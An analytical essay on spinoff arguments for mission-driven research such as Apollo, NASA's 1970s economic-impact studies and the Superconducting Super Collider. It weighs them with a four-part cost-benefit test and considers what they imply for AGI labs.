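# Spinoff arguments for mission-driven research and what they imply for AGI labs

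## What a spinoff argument claims

A spinoff argument defends a research programme by pointing to useful things it produced besides its main aim, such as a material, a piece of software or a new company. People made this argument for defence research and for Apollo, the American programme that landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. They now make it for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though definitions differ.

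The spinoff argument for Apollo is that reaching the Moon forced engineers to solve hard problems in computing, materials and life support, and that their solutions ended up in ordinary products that have been worth more than the programme cost. On this view, Apollo was a good buy even for a taxpayer with no interest in the Moon.

The other version concerns AGI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic whose stated aim is to build AGI. Trying to build it also produces coding tools, tutoring and help with medical research. These benefits are large and people already get them, so the work is worth its cost even if AGI comes late or never.

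Both versions defend a *mission-driven programme*, which is research organised to reach one stated goal. The standard example is Apollo, which needed defending because it was so large. The US government spent about $26 billion on it between 1960 and 1972, according to the KIOS public-radio feature *Space Spinoffs* (2019), and its contractors employed hundreds of thousands of people.

A *spinoff* is a useful product, method or company that comes from a programme aimed at something else. For example, NASA, the US space agency, lists descendants of Apollo's water purifier that kill bacteria in community water supplies. According to NASA's *About Spinoff*, Congress told the agency at its founding to spread its innovations widely, and the agency has published success stories since 1976. The word fits an AGI lab less neatly, because a chatbot that writes code is an early version of what the lab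 is trying to build rather than a by-product of it.

### Why research spills over

A *spillover* is a benefit or harm from research that falls on people who neither paid for it nor did it. A drug company benefits from a spillover when it drops a line of research because a rival published its own failure there. A family living next to a rocket test stand may experience a harmful one. Spinoffs and spillovers overlap, but either can occur without the other. If a firm sells a by-product and captures all of its value, that by-product is a spinoff but not a spillover. A physics result that saves other laboratories a year of work is a spillover even if no product comes from it.

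The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) gave the standard explanation of why this happens. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* treated invention as the production of information. Information is an unusual good because it can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to pass on, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council study of public support for computing research, includes Thomas Jefferson's comparison of sharing information to lighting one candle from another.

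Information is also hard to keep to oneself. Any productive use of it reveals some of it, employees take what they know to new jobs, and patents protect only part of what an inventor has learned. Arrow gives the example of a metal that is found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. The discoverer might be able to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. But a second inventor who hears the news and starts testing chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and so is anyone who benefits from what the second inventor finds. Arrow thought patent laws that let the discoverer charge all these people "would have to be unimaginably complex and subtle". Secrecy doesn't fully protect a discovery either because, as the National Research Council points out, merely learning that something can be done is a step towards finding out how.

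Selling the information openly has a different problem, which is that a buyer cannot judge its value before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward.

Whoever funds research collects only part of its value. The *social return* is the gain to everyone relative to the cost, usually given as a percentage per year. If a firm spends $100 million on a laboratory whose results are worth $30 million a year to the whole economy, the social return is 30 per cent, even if the firm receives only $10 million of that. Estimates of the social return are high. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank on technology policy, summarises a study in which the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimate that each dollar invested in innovation yields between $4 and $20 in social benefits. That is an average over all kinds of research. Clancy observes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*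 that the method cannot show whether government-funded research does better or worse than the average, and the same must be true of any single programme.

Arrow concluded that private firms will do too little research, and that the shortfall will be worst in basic research, whose results serve only as raw material for other research. Nelson had reached a similar view of basic research three years earlier. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his earlier argument, including the advice to do basic research in universities and public laboratories because they are more likely to publish. But he admitted he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent the findings of basic science, since people had done so. The amount of spillover therefore depends partly on law and on who does the research.

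This theory gives the spinoff argument only limited support. It explains why by-products appear and why the income of the organisation that made them understates their value. But it gives no reason to prefer a Moon programme to a cancer institute, because knowledge spreads from both. If anything, Arrow's ranking favours basic research over a mission that mostly assembles things engineers already know how to make.

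### Three strengths of claim

People who cite spinoffs may be making a weak, middle or strong claim, and they often give evidence for one while asserting another.

The weak claim is that by-products exist. A list is enough to prove it, and for any large programme it is almost certainly true.

The middle claim is that by-products offset part of the cost. Supporting it requires estimating how much the by-products are worth and how much of that value is due to the programme, not just listing them. The programme's goal must still justify the rest of the cost. A supporter of Apollo might hold that spinoffs repaid a third of the money and that beating the Soviet Union to the Moon was worth the other two thirds.

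The strong claim is that by-products alone justify the programme, whatever its goal is worth. A study that NASA commissioned in the 1970s from the forecasting firm Chase Econometrics relied on something close to this claim. Chase concluded that a sustained $1 billion rise in NASA's research spending would raise annual national output by $23 billion by 1984, but did not try to judge how well the agency explored space. GAO, Congress's auditor, replied in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) that Chase had not convincingly proved benefits of that size.

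Defenders of a programme move from the weak claim to the strong one by calling its by-products "free". If the Moon landing was going to happen anyway, the water purifier was a bonus. The National Research Council says by-products are free only if the programme "was worth undertaking for its own sake". But people cite spinoffs precisely when someone doubts that it was. The by-products have then become the purpose, and it is fair to ask whether a direct search for them would have been cheaper.

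Under the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the official manual for judging spending proposals, an option that misses its stated objectives cannot count as value for money, whatever else it produces. A British official who wanted to fund a Moon programme for its by-products would therefore have to state those by-products as the objective and compare the programme with other ways of getting them.

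### A four-part test

Moving from the weak claim to the strong one takes four steps. The benefits must

1. come from the programme;
2. not have arrived anyway;
3. exceed what the best other use of the money would have given;
4. still do so once the programme's harms have come off the total.

A spinoff argument requires that the technology came from the programme. Many people credit Tang, Teflon and Velcro to the space programme, but Reviewed's *8 Everyday Technologies We Owe to NASA Research*, a consumer guide otherwise full of praise for NASA, calls all three myths. More often, the difficulty is that credit is shared. Apollo's onboard computer was among the first to use integrated circuits, the ancestors of today's chips, but the military usually gets more of the credit for developing them, as The American Scholar's *The NASA You Never Hear About* acknowledges. Apollo deserves a share of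 the credit for the chip's value, but nobody knows exactly how much.

Whether a benefit would have arrived anyway depends on the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the programme, including what others would have done with its money and staff. The UK government calls outcomes that would have occurred regardless "deadweight", and warns officials that carrying on as usual does not mean nothing will change. Many by-products would have arrived without the programme, but later. If three firms were already close to a cordless drill when a space agency ordered one, the drill would have arrived only a little later without the order. At the Green Book's discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, a benefit of £1,000 that arrives in five years' time is worth £842 today. A programme that delivers it now has therefore added £158, though its defenders will be tempted to claim the full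 £1,000.

Arrow's theory is most definite about how to weigh invention against other uses of the money. Society should put resources into invention until the last dollar spent there does as much good as it would elsewhere. Arrow doubted that anyone could calculate this in advance, and thought the best hope was to estimate future returns from past ones.

*Crowding out* happens when public research reduces the research that others do, by drawing away either staff or money. For example, an agency hires a thousand electrical engineers away from radio manufacturers, and the manufacturers' own projects stop. *Crowding in* happens when public work leads to more private work, as when a chip maker opens a laboratory because of a large government order. A study that follows only the agency's contractors will miss what the radio manufacturers would have invented.

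Harms include pollution and accidents, and less visible waste that the National Research Council describes. A firm may spend heavily on a product barely better than its rival's, because the small improvement is enough to take the rival's customers. Firms may also race to be first, when a six-month lead can be worth a fortune to the winner but very little to the public, which would have had the same product half a year later. Because of these effects, a company's sales can be a poor guide to the good it has done, though the Council did not think the effects strong enough to overturn the general case that markets do too little research.

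Much of the argument over these points is about statistics, two of which get confused. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital used does not explain. If a factory with the same workers and machines turns out 2 per cent more this year than last, its TFP has risen by 2 per cent. The economic value of better technology should appear in TFP. The *fiscal multiplier* is the extra output produced by one extra dollar of government spending. If a dollar raises output by 30 cents, the multiplier is 0.3. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found a multiplier of about that size for the space race, as they explain in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025).

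A high multiplier is not evidence for a spinoff argument, because even paying people to dig holes gives them money that they then spend. The UK government tells its officials to leave such effects out when they compare options, since almost any public spending has them. These effects made up about $2 billion of Chase's $23 billion.

### A worked example

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion. All figures in this example are invented and are present values, so later benefits count for less. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, a billion dollars received in twenty years is worth about half a billion now.

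The programme's supporters claim $60 billion in by-products. Even if every item on their list did come out of the programme, 40 per cent of the value would have come without it, so subtracting that $24 billion leaves $36 billion. The programme also did $6 billion worth of harm, which reduces the total to $30 billion.

The by-products are worth $30 billion, three times the programme's $10 billion cost. Ordinary civilian research would have returned $40 billion for the same money, so the strong claim fails. The middle claim easily holds, since the by-products make up three quarters of what society gave up. The programme was the right choice only if its goal was worth at least the remaining $10 billion.

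The $40 billion assumes a return of $4 for each dollar, the bottom of the range that ITIF reports for innovation in general. As with the $30 billion, the value of any civilian results that would have come anyway must be subtracted, and so must any harm they did. A critic who skips this step overstates the value of the alternative, just as advocates overstate the value of the programme. The inventions that the radio manufacturers' engineers never made should be counted either among the harms or in the value of the alternative, since including them in both would count the same loss twice.

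The result depends heavily on the share of by-products that would have appeared without the programme, which is the hardest figure to know. If that share were only 20 per cent, $42 billion would remain after harms, and the strong claim would succeed. The break-even point is a little over 23 per cent. Two careful people could easily disagree about the share by enough to reach opposite conclusions from the same list of products.

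Whalley advises judging a mission mainly by the value of completing it, rather than by general spillovers. In the example, that value must average $10 billion across success and failure. If the programme has a one in four chance of reaching its goal, and a failed attempt is worth nothing beyond its by-products, success must be worth $40 billion. The dispute over Apollo was about how much a landing was worth, whereas people disagree about whether achieving AGI would be good at all. Anyone who expects it to do net harm must also subtract that expected harm from the $30 billion.

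## The case that missions repay their cost

Few defenders of missions use a calculation like that one. Most argue from history and from the belief that engineers achieve more when given a hard goal than when given a sensible budget for useful products.

The best-known defence is a 1970 letter from Ernst Stuhlinger, associate director for science at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, to Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun working in Zambia. She had asked how he could propose spending billions of dollars on a voyage to Mars while children were starving. Stuhlinger answered with a story about a German count who lived some four centuries earlier. The count gave generously to the poor but also supported a man who ground lenses and mounted them in tubes. The townspeople, worried about plague, resented this. But such lenses led to the microscope, which did more against disease than alms could have. Stuhlinger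 argued more generally that technical progress often comes "not by a direct approach, but by first setting a goal of high challenge".

Stuhlinger's story of the lens grinder doesn't quite support the case for missions. The lens grinder had no deadline or stated goal, so the microscope is an example of the open-ended research that Arrow thought markets neglect most. Stuhlinger is more persuasive about money. He said he would gladly pay more tax for a programme to feed hungry children, but that giving up on Mars would not create one.

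In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan traced the role of American defence programmes and military purchasing in six technologies: mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. Economists call these *general-purpose technologies* because many industries adopt them and each then makes further inventions with them. Ruttan argued that most would have come substantially later without military money, though he did not claim that only the military could have produced them. He doubted that private firms, or a government without an enemy, would commit so much money for so long to projects with such uncertain results.

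In *Mission Economy* (2021), Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, takes Apollo as a model for work on problems such as climate change, where there is no enemy to beat. In a 2018 report for the European Commission, she wrote that a mission should be "targeted, measurable and time-bound", and that governments should back many competing solutions and expect some to fail. She emphasizes Apollo's by-products, but she needs only the middle claim, that by-products offset part of the cost, because many people want the goals of her proposed missions anyway.

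Stuhlinger's and Ruttan's point about money is the best answer to the four-part test, which compares a programme with the best other use of its funds. A defender can say that the best other use was never available. Congress voted for Apollo because of the Soviet Union, and if it had rejected Apollo, it would not have spent the $26 billion on cancer research. If the real alternative was a slightly lower tax bill, the by-products should be compared with something worth much less. This argument works well for judging a past decision, but it doesn't help an official who already has the money and is free to choose how to spend it.

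### How by-products get out of a mission

A new component is often worse value at first than the one it replaces. In the early 1960s an integrated circuit, which puts several transistors on one piece of silicon, cost far more than the same circuit wired together from separate parts. Manufacturers could lower the price only by making many and learning from the faulty ones, and ordinary customers didn't want many at that price. Two government projects did, because the designers of Apollo's onboard computer and of the guidance system for the Air Force's Minuteman II nuclear missile cared much more about weight and reliability than about price. According to John Tilton's 1971 history of the semiconductor industry, the average American integrated circuit cost $50 in 1962, when defence and space buyers took the entire output. By 1968 it cost $2.33 and they took 37 per cent.

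One of the best arguments for this channel comes from a critic. In *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables*, the space-policy analyst Pike (1995) points out that a lack of technology seldom holds products back. Betamax cassettes and laser video-discs worked, but failed because too few people bought them. Pike means this as an objection to spinoffs, and it is a good one against an unused NASA patent, but Apollo and Minuteman supplied buyers for the technology.

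The missions helped the integrated circuit reach the market sooner, but they did not invent it. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild had come up with it in 1958 and 1959, before there was a Moon programme. In 1975 the consulting firm Mathematica tried to estimate for NASA what this kind of speed-up was worth. Hertzfeld describes the method in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, a review of the early space studies. Mathematica took four technologies (integrated circuits, gas turbine engines, insulation for very cold liquids, and a structural-analysis program called NASTRAN) and estimated how much sooner each had reached the market because of NASA's requirements. It put the gain at $7 billion over the ten years from 1975, in 1975 dollars. Mathematica was measuring the right thing, but it never worked out what the four technologies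 had cost, and it had chosen four that it already knew were successes.

A mission can also produce spinoffs by setting a requirement that existing methods can't meet and that nobody is free to relax. NASA had to know how the structure of a large vehicle would behave before building it, and NASTRAN, the program its engineers used to find out, works just as well on a car. Strict standards can help a contractor sell other things too. European space contractors told researchers that having met a space agency's specifications brought them extra business, though they presumably took some of it from rivals, in which case the public gained little.

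Those interviews, the best early evidence that missions pay off through trained people, were part of a study that economists at Louis Pasteur University in Strasbourg carried out for the European Space Agency in 1978. The team surveyed over 80 per cent of the agency's contractors, who put their benefits at 2.7 times the value of their contracts. New technology accounted for about 22 per cent of this. The largest part, about 35 per cent, came from what staff had learned and from keeping skilled teams together. Space was only around 3 per cent of these firms' business, yet about two thirds of the benefit came in their other work, which makes sense if the benefit was mostly in what people knew. The contractors supplied the estimates, including forecasts for the last few years covered, and the team did not regard the ratio as a complete return on investment, although Hertzfeld notes that much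 of the later literature read it that way. The team also did not ask what the same engineers would have learned on other jobs.

Missions can also produce shared tools and standards, and the usual example is ARPANET. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, started this computer network in 1969 so that researchers at different sites could use one another's expensive machines. Very different computers had to exchange data, so the researchers developed common rules and published them for anyone to use. In 1983 ARPANET switched to the rules the internet still uses. A company that builds on an open standard does not have to invent a network or persuade customers to join it, and every new user makes the network more useful to the rest. In the 1970s IBM and other computer makers were designing networks around their own equipment, but ARPA had no equipment to sell, which suggests that the public funding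 mattered at least as much as the mission.

### Two estimates from the 1970s

This explains how a mission *could* repay its cost. The numbers people quote to show that one did go back largely to two studies of NASA from the 1970s. By then, the agency had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon and needed new reasons for its budget. In *Economic Impact of Large Public Programs*, a Columbia University study made with NASA's help, Ginzberg, Kuhn and colleagues (1976) remarked that every large programme "tarnishes with time", because the money it uses could start something else.

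The Midwest Research Institute's 1971 estimate started from the growth in American output that extra labour and capital could not explain. The institute subtracted the parts it attributed to education, health, demography, working hours and economies of scale, and assigned the rest to research. It then related that gain to all past research spending, public and private, assuming that each year's research yields returns for 18 years and then stops. It credited NASA with a share of the gain equal to NASA's share of the research. On this basis, the $29 billion that NASA spent between 1959 and 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, about 7 to 1, or 33 per cent a year.

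This calculation uses no information specific to space research. If every research dollar earns the same return, moving a billion dollars from rockets to dentistry would leave national output unchanged. Pike is right about the Midwest study when he complains that people say such studies "concluded" that NASA's research pays well, when the researchers had only assumed that it pays as well as other research.

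He is wrong about Chase Econometrics, which did try to measure NASA separately. Its report, *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending* (Evans 1976), used regression, a statistical method that finds the combination of factors that best tracks past changes in something, in this case yearly productivity growth between 1960 and 1974. The factors were NASA's research spending, everyone else's research spending, the mix of high- and low-technology industries, and how close the economy was to full capacity. Evans let the effect of research on productivity growth start two years after the money was spent, peak in the fifth year and end by the eighth.

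NASA came out astonishingly well. The coefficient on its research was 0.426, against 0.074 for all other research, so a NASA dollar went with nearly six times as much productivity growth as any other research dollar. From there Evans reached the famous figure in stages:

- An extra $1 billion for NASA in 1975 alone adds nothing to output for four years. It adds $0.26 billion in 1979, and the gain climbs to $4.26 billion a year by 1984 and stays there. This is a return of 43 per cent a year, or 38 per cent if the gains do not last for ever.
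- An extra $1 billion every year from 1975 produces a stack of these gains, which add up to $14 billion in 1984.
- In Chase's model of the whole economy, higher productivity also lowers prices, which raises real incomes and spending. This lifts the gain in 1984 to $23 billion, about 2 per cent of output.

These figures are all in 1958 dollars. Supporters of NASA later quoted a return of $23 for every $1, which is a mistake even if Chase's estimates are right. The $23 billion is the gain in a single year, after ten years of extra spending. Over the whole decade, by Hertzfeld's account, Chase's model gave $83 billion of extra output for $10 billion of extra spending, or about 8 to 1.

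Senator William Proxmire, who disliked much of NASA's budget, asked GAO to check the study. GAO thought it was useful as exploratory research but found the equation too unstable for its results to be relied on heavily. Chase had tried about 60 versions of the equation and kept the one that looked best, but had not documented its criteria very well. With enough attempts, some equation will fit well by luck, and this is more likely with only 15 years of data and several factors to fit. Hertzfeld adds that the capacity factor influenced the results more than research did, and that the equation may have reflected a coincidence between NASA's budget and the business cycle.

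GAO's other objection would stand even if the equation were sound. In a passage that Pike quotes, it said the study was "not crucial" to deciding NASA's budget, because defence procurement, energy research or a tax cut could have similar effects. Part of Chase's own report illustrates this. Evans worked out what would have happened in 1975 if the government had moved $1 billion to NASA from its other non-defence programmes. Manufacturing would have gained 20,000 jobs, but total output, adjusted for inflation, would have been $820.7 billion either way.

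In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the analysis with longer and better data. This time Chase found no statistically significant effect of NASA's research on productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had also estimated the effect industry by industry, and found a positive effect for three industries, a negative one for 33 and none distinguishable from zero for 16. The negative results presumably don't mean that NASA's research lowered productivity. The Bureau attributed its results partly to the short period, and suspected that its measure of NASA research was picking up government orders instead.

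The zero estimate does not show that NASA's research was worthless either. The agency's research spending was about a quarter of one per cent of national output, which is less than the error in measuring that output, so even a large return could easily go undetected. But the 43 per cent figure no longer had support. Better estimates came only when economists compared places that got a lot of space work with places that got little.

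### Counting products instead

Another approach is to add up what particular by-products were worth. In 1977 the consultants Mathtech compared benefits with costs for nine of NASA's more successful ones. The ratios ran from 3 to 1, for research on how trains behave on their tracks, to 340 to 1, for a zinc-rich coating. The ratio was 4 to 1 for a cardiac pacemaker and 41 to 1 for a laser tool for cataracts. Mathtech counted only the cost of turning research results into products, reasoning that NASA would have done the original research anyway for its missions. That is reasonable for deciding whether to run a technology-transfer office, but it can't help justify the missions, because the method is based on the assumption that they would happen anyway.

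The Chapman Research Group did a broader study for NASA in 1989. It examined technologies featured in the agency's annual *Spinoff* report from 1978 to 1986 and found over $21 billion in sales and savings. But Pike reports that only about $5 billion of this came from products, processes or companies that would not have existed without NASA, including $1.6 billion from medical instruments. NASA's contribution to the other $16 billion ranged from slight to substantial, and more than $10 billion of that came from commercial aircraft sales. NASA's budget over the same years was about $55 billion. Pike divided the $5 billion by the $55 billion and concluded that spinoffs return about ten cents on the dollar.

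Sales don't measure what society gains. In an invented example, a NASA-derived heart monitor costs $900 to make and sells for $1,000, and the hospital that buys it would have paid up to $3,000. The gain is $2,100, of which $100 goes to the maker and $2,000 to the hospital. Economists call the hospital's share *consumer surplus*. But if the hospital could have bought a rival monitor with the same production cost and price that was worth $2,950 to it, the gain from the NASA-derived monitor is only $50, even though its sales are still $1,000.

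Pike's ten cents could therefore be much too low or much too high. It could be too low because benefits to users can be large. *Measuring the Returns to NASA Life Sciences Research and Development* counts only the gains to the companies that made the products, and says this leaves out very large benefits to buyers, such as procedures that spare patients surgery. It could be too high because the $5 billion of sales includes the cost of labor and materials that could have made something else.

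The sales and the spending also come from different periods. Hertzfeld cites data on 87 inventions by NASA contractors that took an average of 5.2 years from first funding to first commercial use, and says that a major product can take 20 years to spread. Many of the sales in Chapman's total must therefore have come from research in the 1960s, while much of what NASA paid for in 1985 had not yet reached the market.

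Pike also counts NASA's entire budget as the cost of its spinoffs. That is the right calculation for answering someone who says spinoffs alone justify NASA, but it is unfair to anyone who thinks the Voyager probes' pictures of Jupiter were worth paying for. He makes an exception for aeronautics, where he compares $2.5 billion of research with the $10 billion of aircraft sales and calls it a 4-to-1 payoff, even though he excluded the category those sales belong to when he calculated the ten cents.

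The part of Pike's critique that holds up is still damaging. NASA's own contractor looked for by-products among the agency's published success stories and could attribute only about a quarter of the money to things that would not otherwise have existed.

### What NASA counts now

NASA's *Economic Impact Report* (2024) states that the agency's activities "generated more than $75 billion in total economic output" and supported more than 304,000 jobs in fiscal year 2023. The news article *NASA generated $76 billion for US economy in 2023, report says* compares this with a budget of $25.4 billion, which makes it look like a three-to-one return. NASA still gives the figure on its public impact page.

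The number comes from Zelalem, Drucker and Sonmez (2024), in *NASA Economic Impact Study 2023*. They started with the $26.8 billion that NASA spent on staff and purchases, then added the business this created for contractors and suppliers, and consumer spending by all the workers involved. To estimate these additions, they used IMPLAN, a commercial model of who buys from whom, which NASA (2022) also used for an earlier total of $71.2 billion.

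Output in such a model means sales at every stage of production. If a mill sells $20 of aluminium to a firm that makes it into a $100 fuel tank, output rises by $120, although the finished tank is worth only $100. Zelalem and colleagues attribute only $27.6 billion in labour income to NASA, hardly more than the agency spent. They describe jobs as "supported" rather than "created" because NASA's money often sustains existing jobs. They also warn that their multipliers, such as 16 further jobs for every job at NASA, are unusually large because the analysis treats everything NASA buys from contractors as a knock-on effect.

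The method does not account for what the $26.8 billion would have done elsewhere, though almost any public spending has knock-on effects like these. Kantor and Whalley's multiplier for the space race was far lower, at about 0.3. More importantly for a spinoff argument, the calculation leaves out technology entirely, so the total would still be $75.6 billion if NASA had paid the same contractors to build the same rockets and then scrapped them.

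## The case for funding the benefit directly

Critics of spinoff arguments have a simple alternative: anyone who wants better medical devices should pay for research on medical devices. Their argument has three premises:

1. Money and skilled people are limited, so a mission takes both from other work.
2. A mission's by-products are incidental. Its managers choose projects for the sake of the goal, and if one of them also helps a hospital, that is luck.
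3. Research aimed at a benefit produces it at lower cost than research aimed at something else.

The argument doesn't apply to a mission whose goal alone justifies its full cost. It also doesn't assume that by-products are rare, since a mission could produce hundreds of them and still be an expensive way to get them.

### Four critics of missions

In the 1960s, supporters of the space programme often compared it to the railways, which Americans credited with transforming their economy. The economic historian Robert Fogel had just cast doubt on that belief by estimating what it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by canal, river and wagon. He found that the railways had saved less than 5 per cent of that year's national output. He then examined the comparison with space in *Railroads as an analogy to the space effort* (1966). Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, count him among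 the first economists to doubt that mission research would produce commercially useful technology. If canals could have carried most of the freight that railways were built to carry, then a rocket's side effects may be replaceable too.

Richard Nelson's *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not fix its slums. Nelson answered that engineers knew how to work on the landing and few people stood to lose by it, whereas nobody knew how to make poor children's schools much better, and people disagreed about what "better" meant.

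This counts against using Apollo as a model, but it also weakens the case for direct funding. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), Nelson observed that medicine had learned to prevent or cure many deadly diseases while methods of educating children had barely improved. Governments paid directly for education throughout that time. The third premise therefore holds only in fields where researchers know how to make progress.

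*Beyond Spinoff* (1992), by John Alic and four co-authors, argued that Washington had treated spinoff from defence as automatic and free, which let the government help civilian industry without admitting to an industrial policy. But companies had to spend heavily to turn military designs into products, and by the 1980s commercial electronics was often ahead of military electronics. The book called for the government to support commercial technology openly.

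*Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), which Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula edited partly as an answer to Mazzucato, is more sceptical of government. It argues that officials seldom know which technology will work, and that large grants attract companies that are good at winning grants. Those objections would also apply to a government programme for medical devices. People who agree that spinoffs are a bad reason to fund a mission can therefore disagree about what to fund instead.

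### The Superconducting Super Collider

The argument was debated most fully in public when American physicists asked Congress to fund the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator 53 miles around. It would have smashed protons together at more than twenty times the energy of the most powerful American machine, and physicists hoped to learn, among other things, why particles have mass. In 1988 the Department of Energy expected it to cost $5.3 billion, but by 1993 the projected cost had risen to $11 billion.

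Supporters of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) promised by-products as well as knowledge. The historian Joseph Martin, in *Fundamental Disputations*, describes how the collider's director, Roy Schwitters, told senators that it would help computing, semiconductors and medical imaging. The cosmologist George Smoot told them about sharing a plane with cataract patients on their way to laser surgery, to show that nobody knows what uses physics will have. President Clinton's science adviser, Gibbons (1993), in *Statement of the Honorable John H. Gibbons*, added tunnel drilling, precision surveying and "totally unexpected new technologies", but said only that the inventions would "pay back some fraction of its costs", which is the middle claim. Leon Lederman, a Nobel laureate who badly wanted the collider, disliked this argument and told senators that technological benefits would be "a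 crazy reason to build the SSC".

The most specific promise concerned superconducting magnets, whose coils carry current without resistance when very cold. The collider needed about 10,000 of them over five years, while American manufacturers were making 400 to 600 a year. Supporters hoped the collider would do for magnets what Apollo and Minuteman had done for the integrated circuit.

Webre (1988), in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a Congressional Budget Office study, used the collider's own cost estimates to check whether building it would make superconducting magnets much cheaper. Labour and factory overheads made up only 27 per cent of a magnet's cost, so even if practice cut them by a fifth, the magnet would be just 5.4 per cent cheaper. Cheaper cable might save another 3 to 6 per cent. Webre put the total saving at 10 to 15 per cent at the very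 most, which is generous, since his own figures add up to about 8 to 11 per cent. By comparison, the price of an integrated circuit had fallen by 95 per cent in six years. Webre also expected demand to collapse once the collider had its magnets, leaving manufacturers with new factories and few customers.

Supporters could also cite a 1984 study by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which found that each franc it spent with high-technology suppliers brought them three francs of sales to other customers. CERN asked 160 suppliers for estimates, and some earlier forecasts of this kind proved about right in total when it checked them. But Webre points out that the study treated all those sales as new to the economy, when some probably came from rivals, as with the European space contractors. One supplier, for example, won more business because its CERN contracts had got it into a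 trade association.

### Who gets credit for MRI

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners use superconducting magnets, and some supporters of the collider credited particle physics for them. Webre partly agreed. In his account, Fermilab, the national accelerator laboratory near Chicago, needed 990 superconducting magnets for a new machine and found no company that could supply them. It worked with contractors to develop ways to make the cable and the magnets, and the cable makers then found other uses for what they had learned. Webre thought that superconductors might have reached the market eventually anyway, but that Fermilab sped this up and paid for the early development.

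Other physicists were furious. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids, was leaving a Senate hearing behind Steven Weinberg, who had testified for the collider. A senator stopped Weinberg to thank him for his role in developing MRI. In a letter that Woit (2013) quotes in *Anderson 90th*, Anderson recalled that he and his close friends had done most of the basic research behind the magnets. Another Nobel laureate, Nicolaas Bloembergen, told a Fermilab official that MRI "would be alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed". James Krumhansl, a former president of the American Physical Society, called the promises made for the collider "fictitious and ethically irresponsible".

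These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Anderson's colleagues may have done the science while Fermilab taught industry to make cable in bulk. The question would then be how many years Fermilab saved. Neither account supports funding medical devices directly, because neither Anderson and his colleagues nor Fermilab were trying to build a scanner.

Anderson wrote in *The Case Against the SSC* that he opposed the project only "insofar as it competes for resources which I see as needed more elsewhere". His concern was reasonable, since Webre calculated that construction would take about 7 per cent of all federal money for basic research for five years, although particle physicists were about 3 per cent of basic researchers. But Anderson also complained to senators about research with "deliverables" and short-term goals. Instead of funding specific benefits directly, he wanted to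 give small laboratories money to follow their curiosity, which he expected to produce more useful technology than the collider would.

### What Congress decided

On 24 June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 280 to 150 to stop funding the collider. Jim Slattery, who proposed the cut, said the vote "in one word, is about money, and a lot of it", according to the American Institute of Physics' *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). The Senate voted 57 to 42 to keep funding the collider. In October negotiators from both chambers ended the project, which had spent about $2 billion and was about one-fifth complete.

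The House's vote against the collider was not a verdict on spinoffs. The day before, it had saved NASA's space station by a single vote, and people had made the same kinds of claims for the station's by-products. The American Institute of Physics reported that jobs were a decisive factor, with some 75,000 depending on the station and about 4,000 on the collider. The collider had also doubled in price, failed to attract foreign partners and lost its patron when George Bush of Texas left the White House. Martin thinks critics like Anderson mattered mainly because they let members vote against the collider without seeming to oppose science.

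### By-products that nobody can name

Defenders of missions have three main replies to the case for direct funding. One is that you can't pay directly for something nobody has thought of yet.

The World Wide Web is their best example. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN so that physicists could share information, and CERN gave the software away in April 1993. That August, Gibbons listed the collider's likely by-products for the Senate. He mentioned data systems for experiments but nothing like the Web, which was still small and has since mattered far more than anything he listed.

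But direct funders can choose a field, such as medical imaging, and pay for many different projects in it without naming a product. Research of that kind also produces unexpected results. In the late 1950s the US Navy paid for work on thin-film circuits as an alternative to integrated circuits. Webre says the project's only result was to improve photolithography, the use of light to print patterns on a surface, which became essential to making integrated circuits. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, 2019) traced company patents to grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. About half the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted.

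The reply therefore works only if missions produce *more* valuable surprises per dollar than research with a practical aim. Patents offer a partial test, because they record where an idea came from and which industries later used it. Pike quotes a 1990 German study that applied this test to space research and found very little spinoff from highly specialised projects. Patents would miss the Web, though, because CERN never patented it. Even so, the Web may have owed little to particle physics as such. The University of Minnesota released a rival system called Gopher in 1991, for finding information on campus, and in 1993 it still carried more traffic than the Web.

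### Money that follows the goal

Another reply is that a vivid goal raises money that would never otherwise have gone to research, which would make the first premise false, at least about money. This requires voters to be willing to pay for the mission but not for the benefit itself. That was probably true of Apollo, as Stuhlinger argued, but it isn't true in general. Beating cancer is a vivid goal too, and *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists two presidential campaigns against cancer and a doubling of the National Institutes of Health's budget among politicians' large commitments to science.

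This reply is the easiest of the three to test, since budgets are public. The test is whether total research spending rises by a mission's full cost when it starts, and whether other research gets the money when it ends. Woit remembers telling mathematicians who hoped to gain from the collider's cancellation that there would be less money for science. He was right about the first year, when Congress spent the $640 million meant for construction on closing the project down. But this is only one case, and Anderson was worried about what the collider would do to other budgets over a decade of rising costs.

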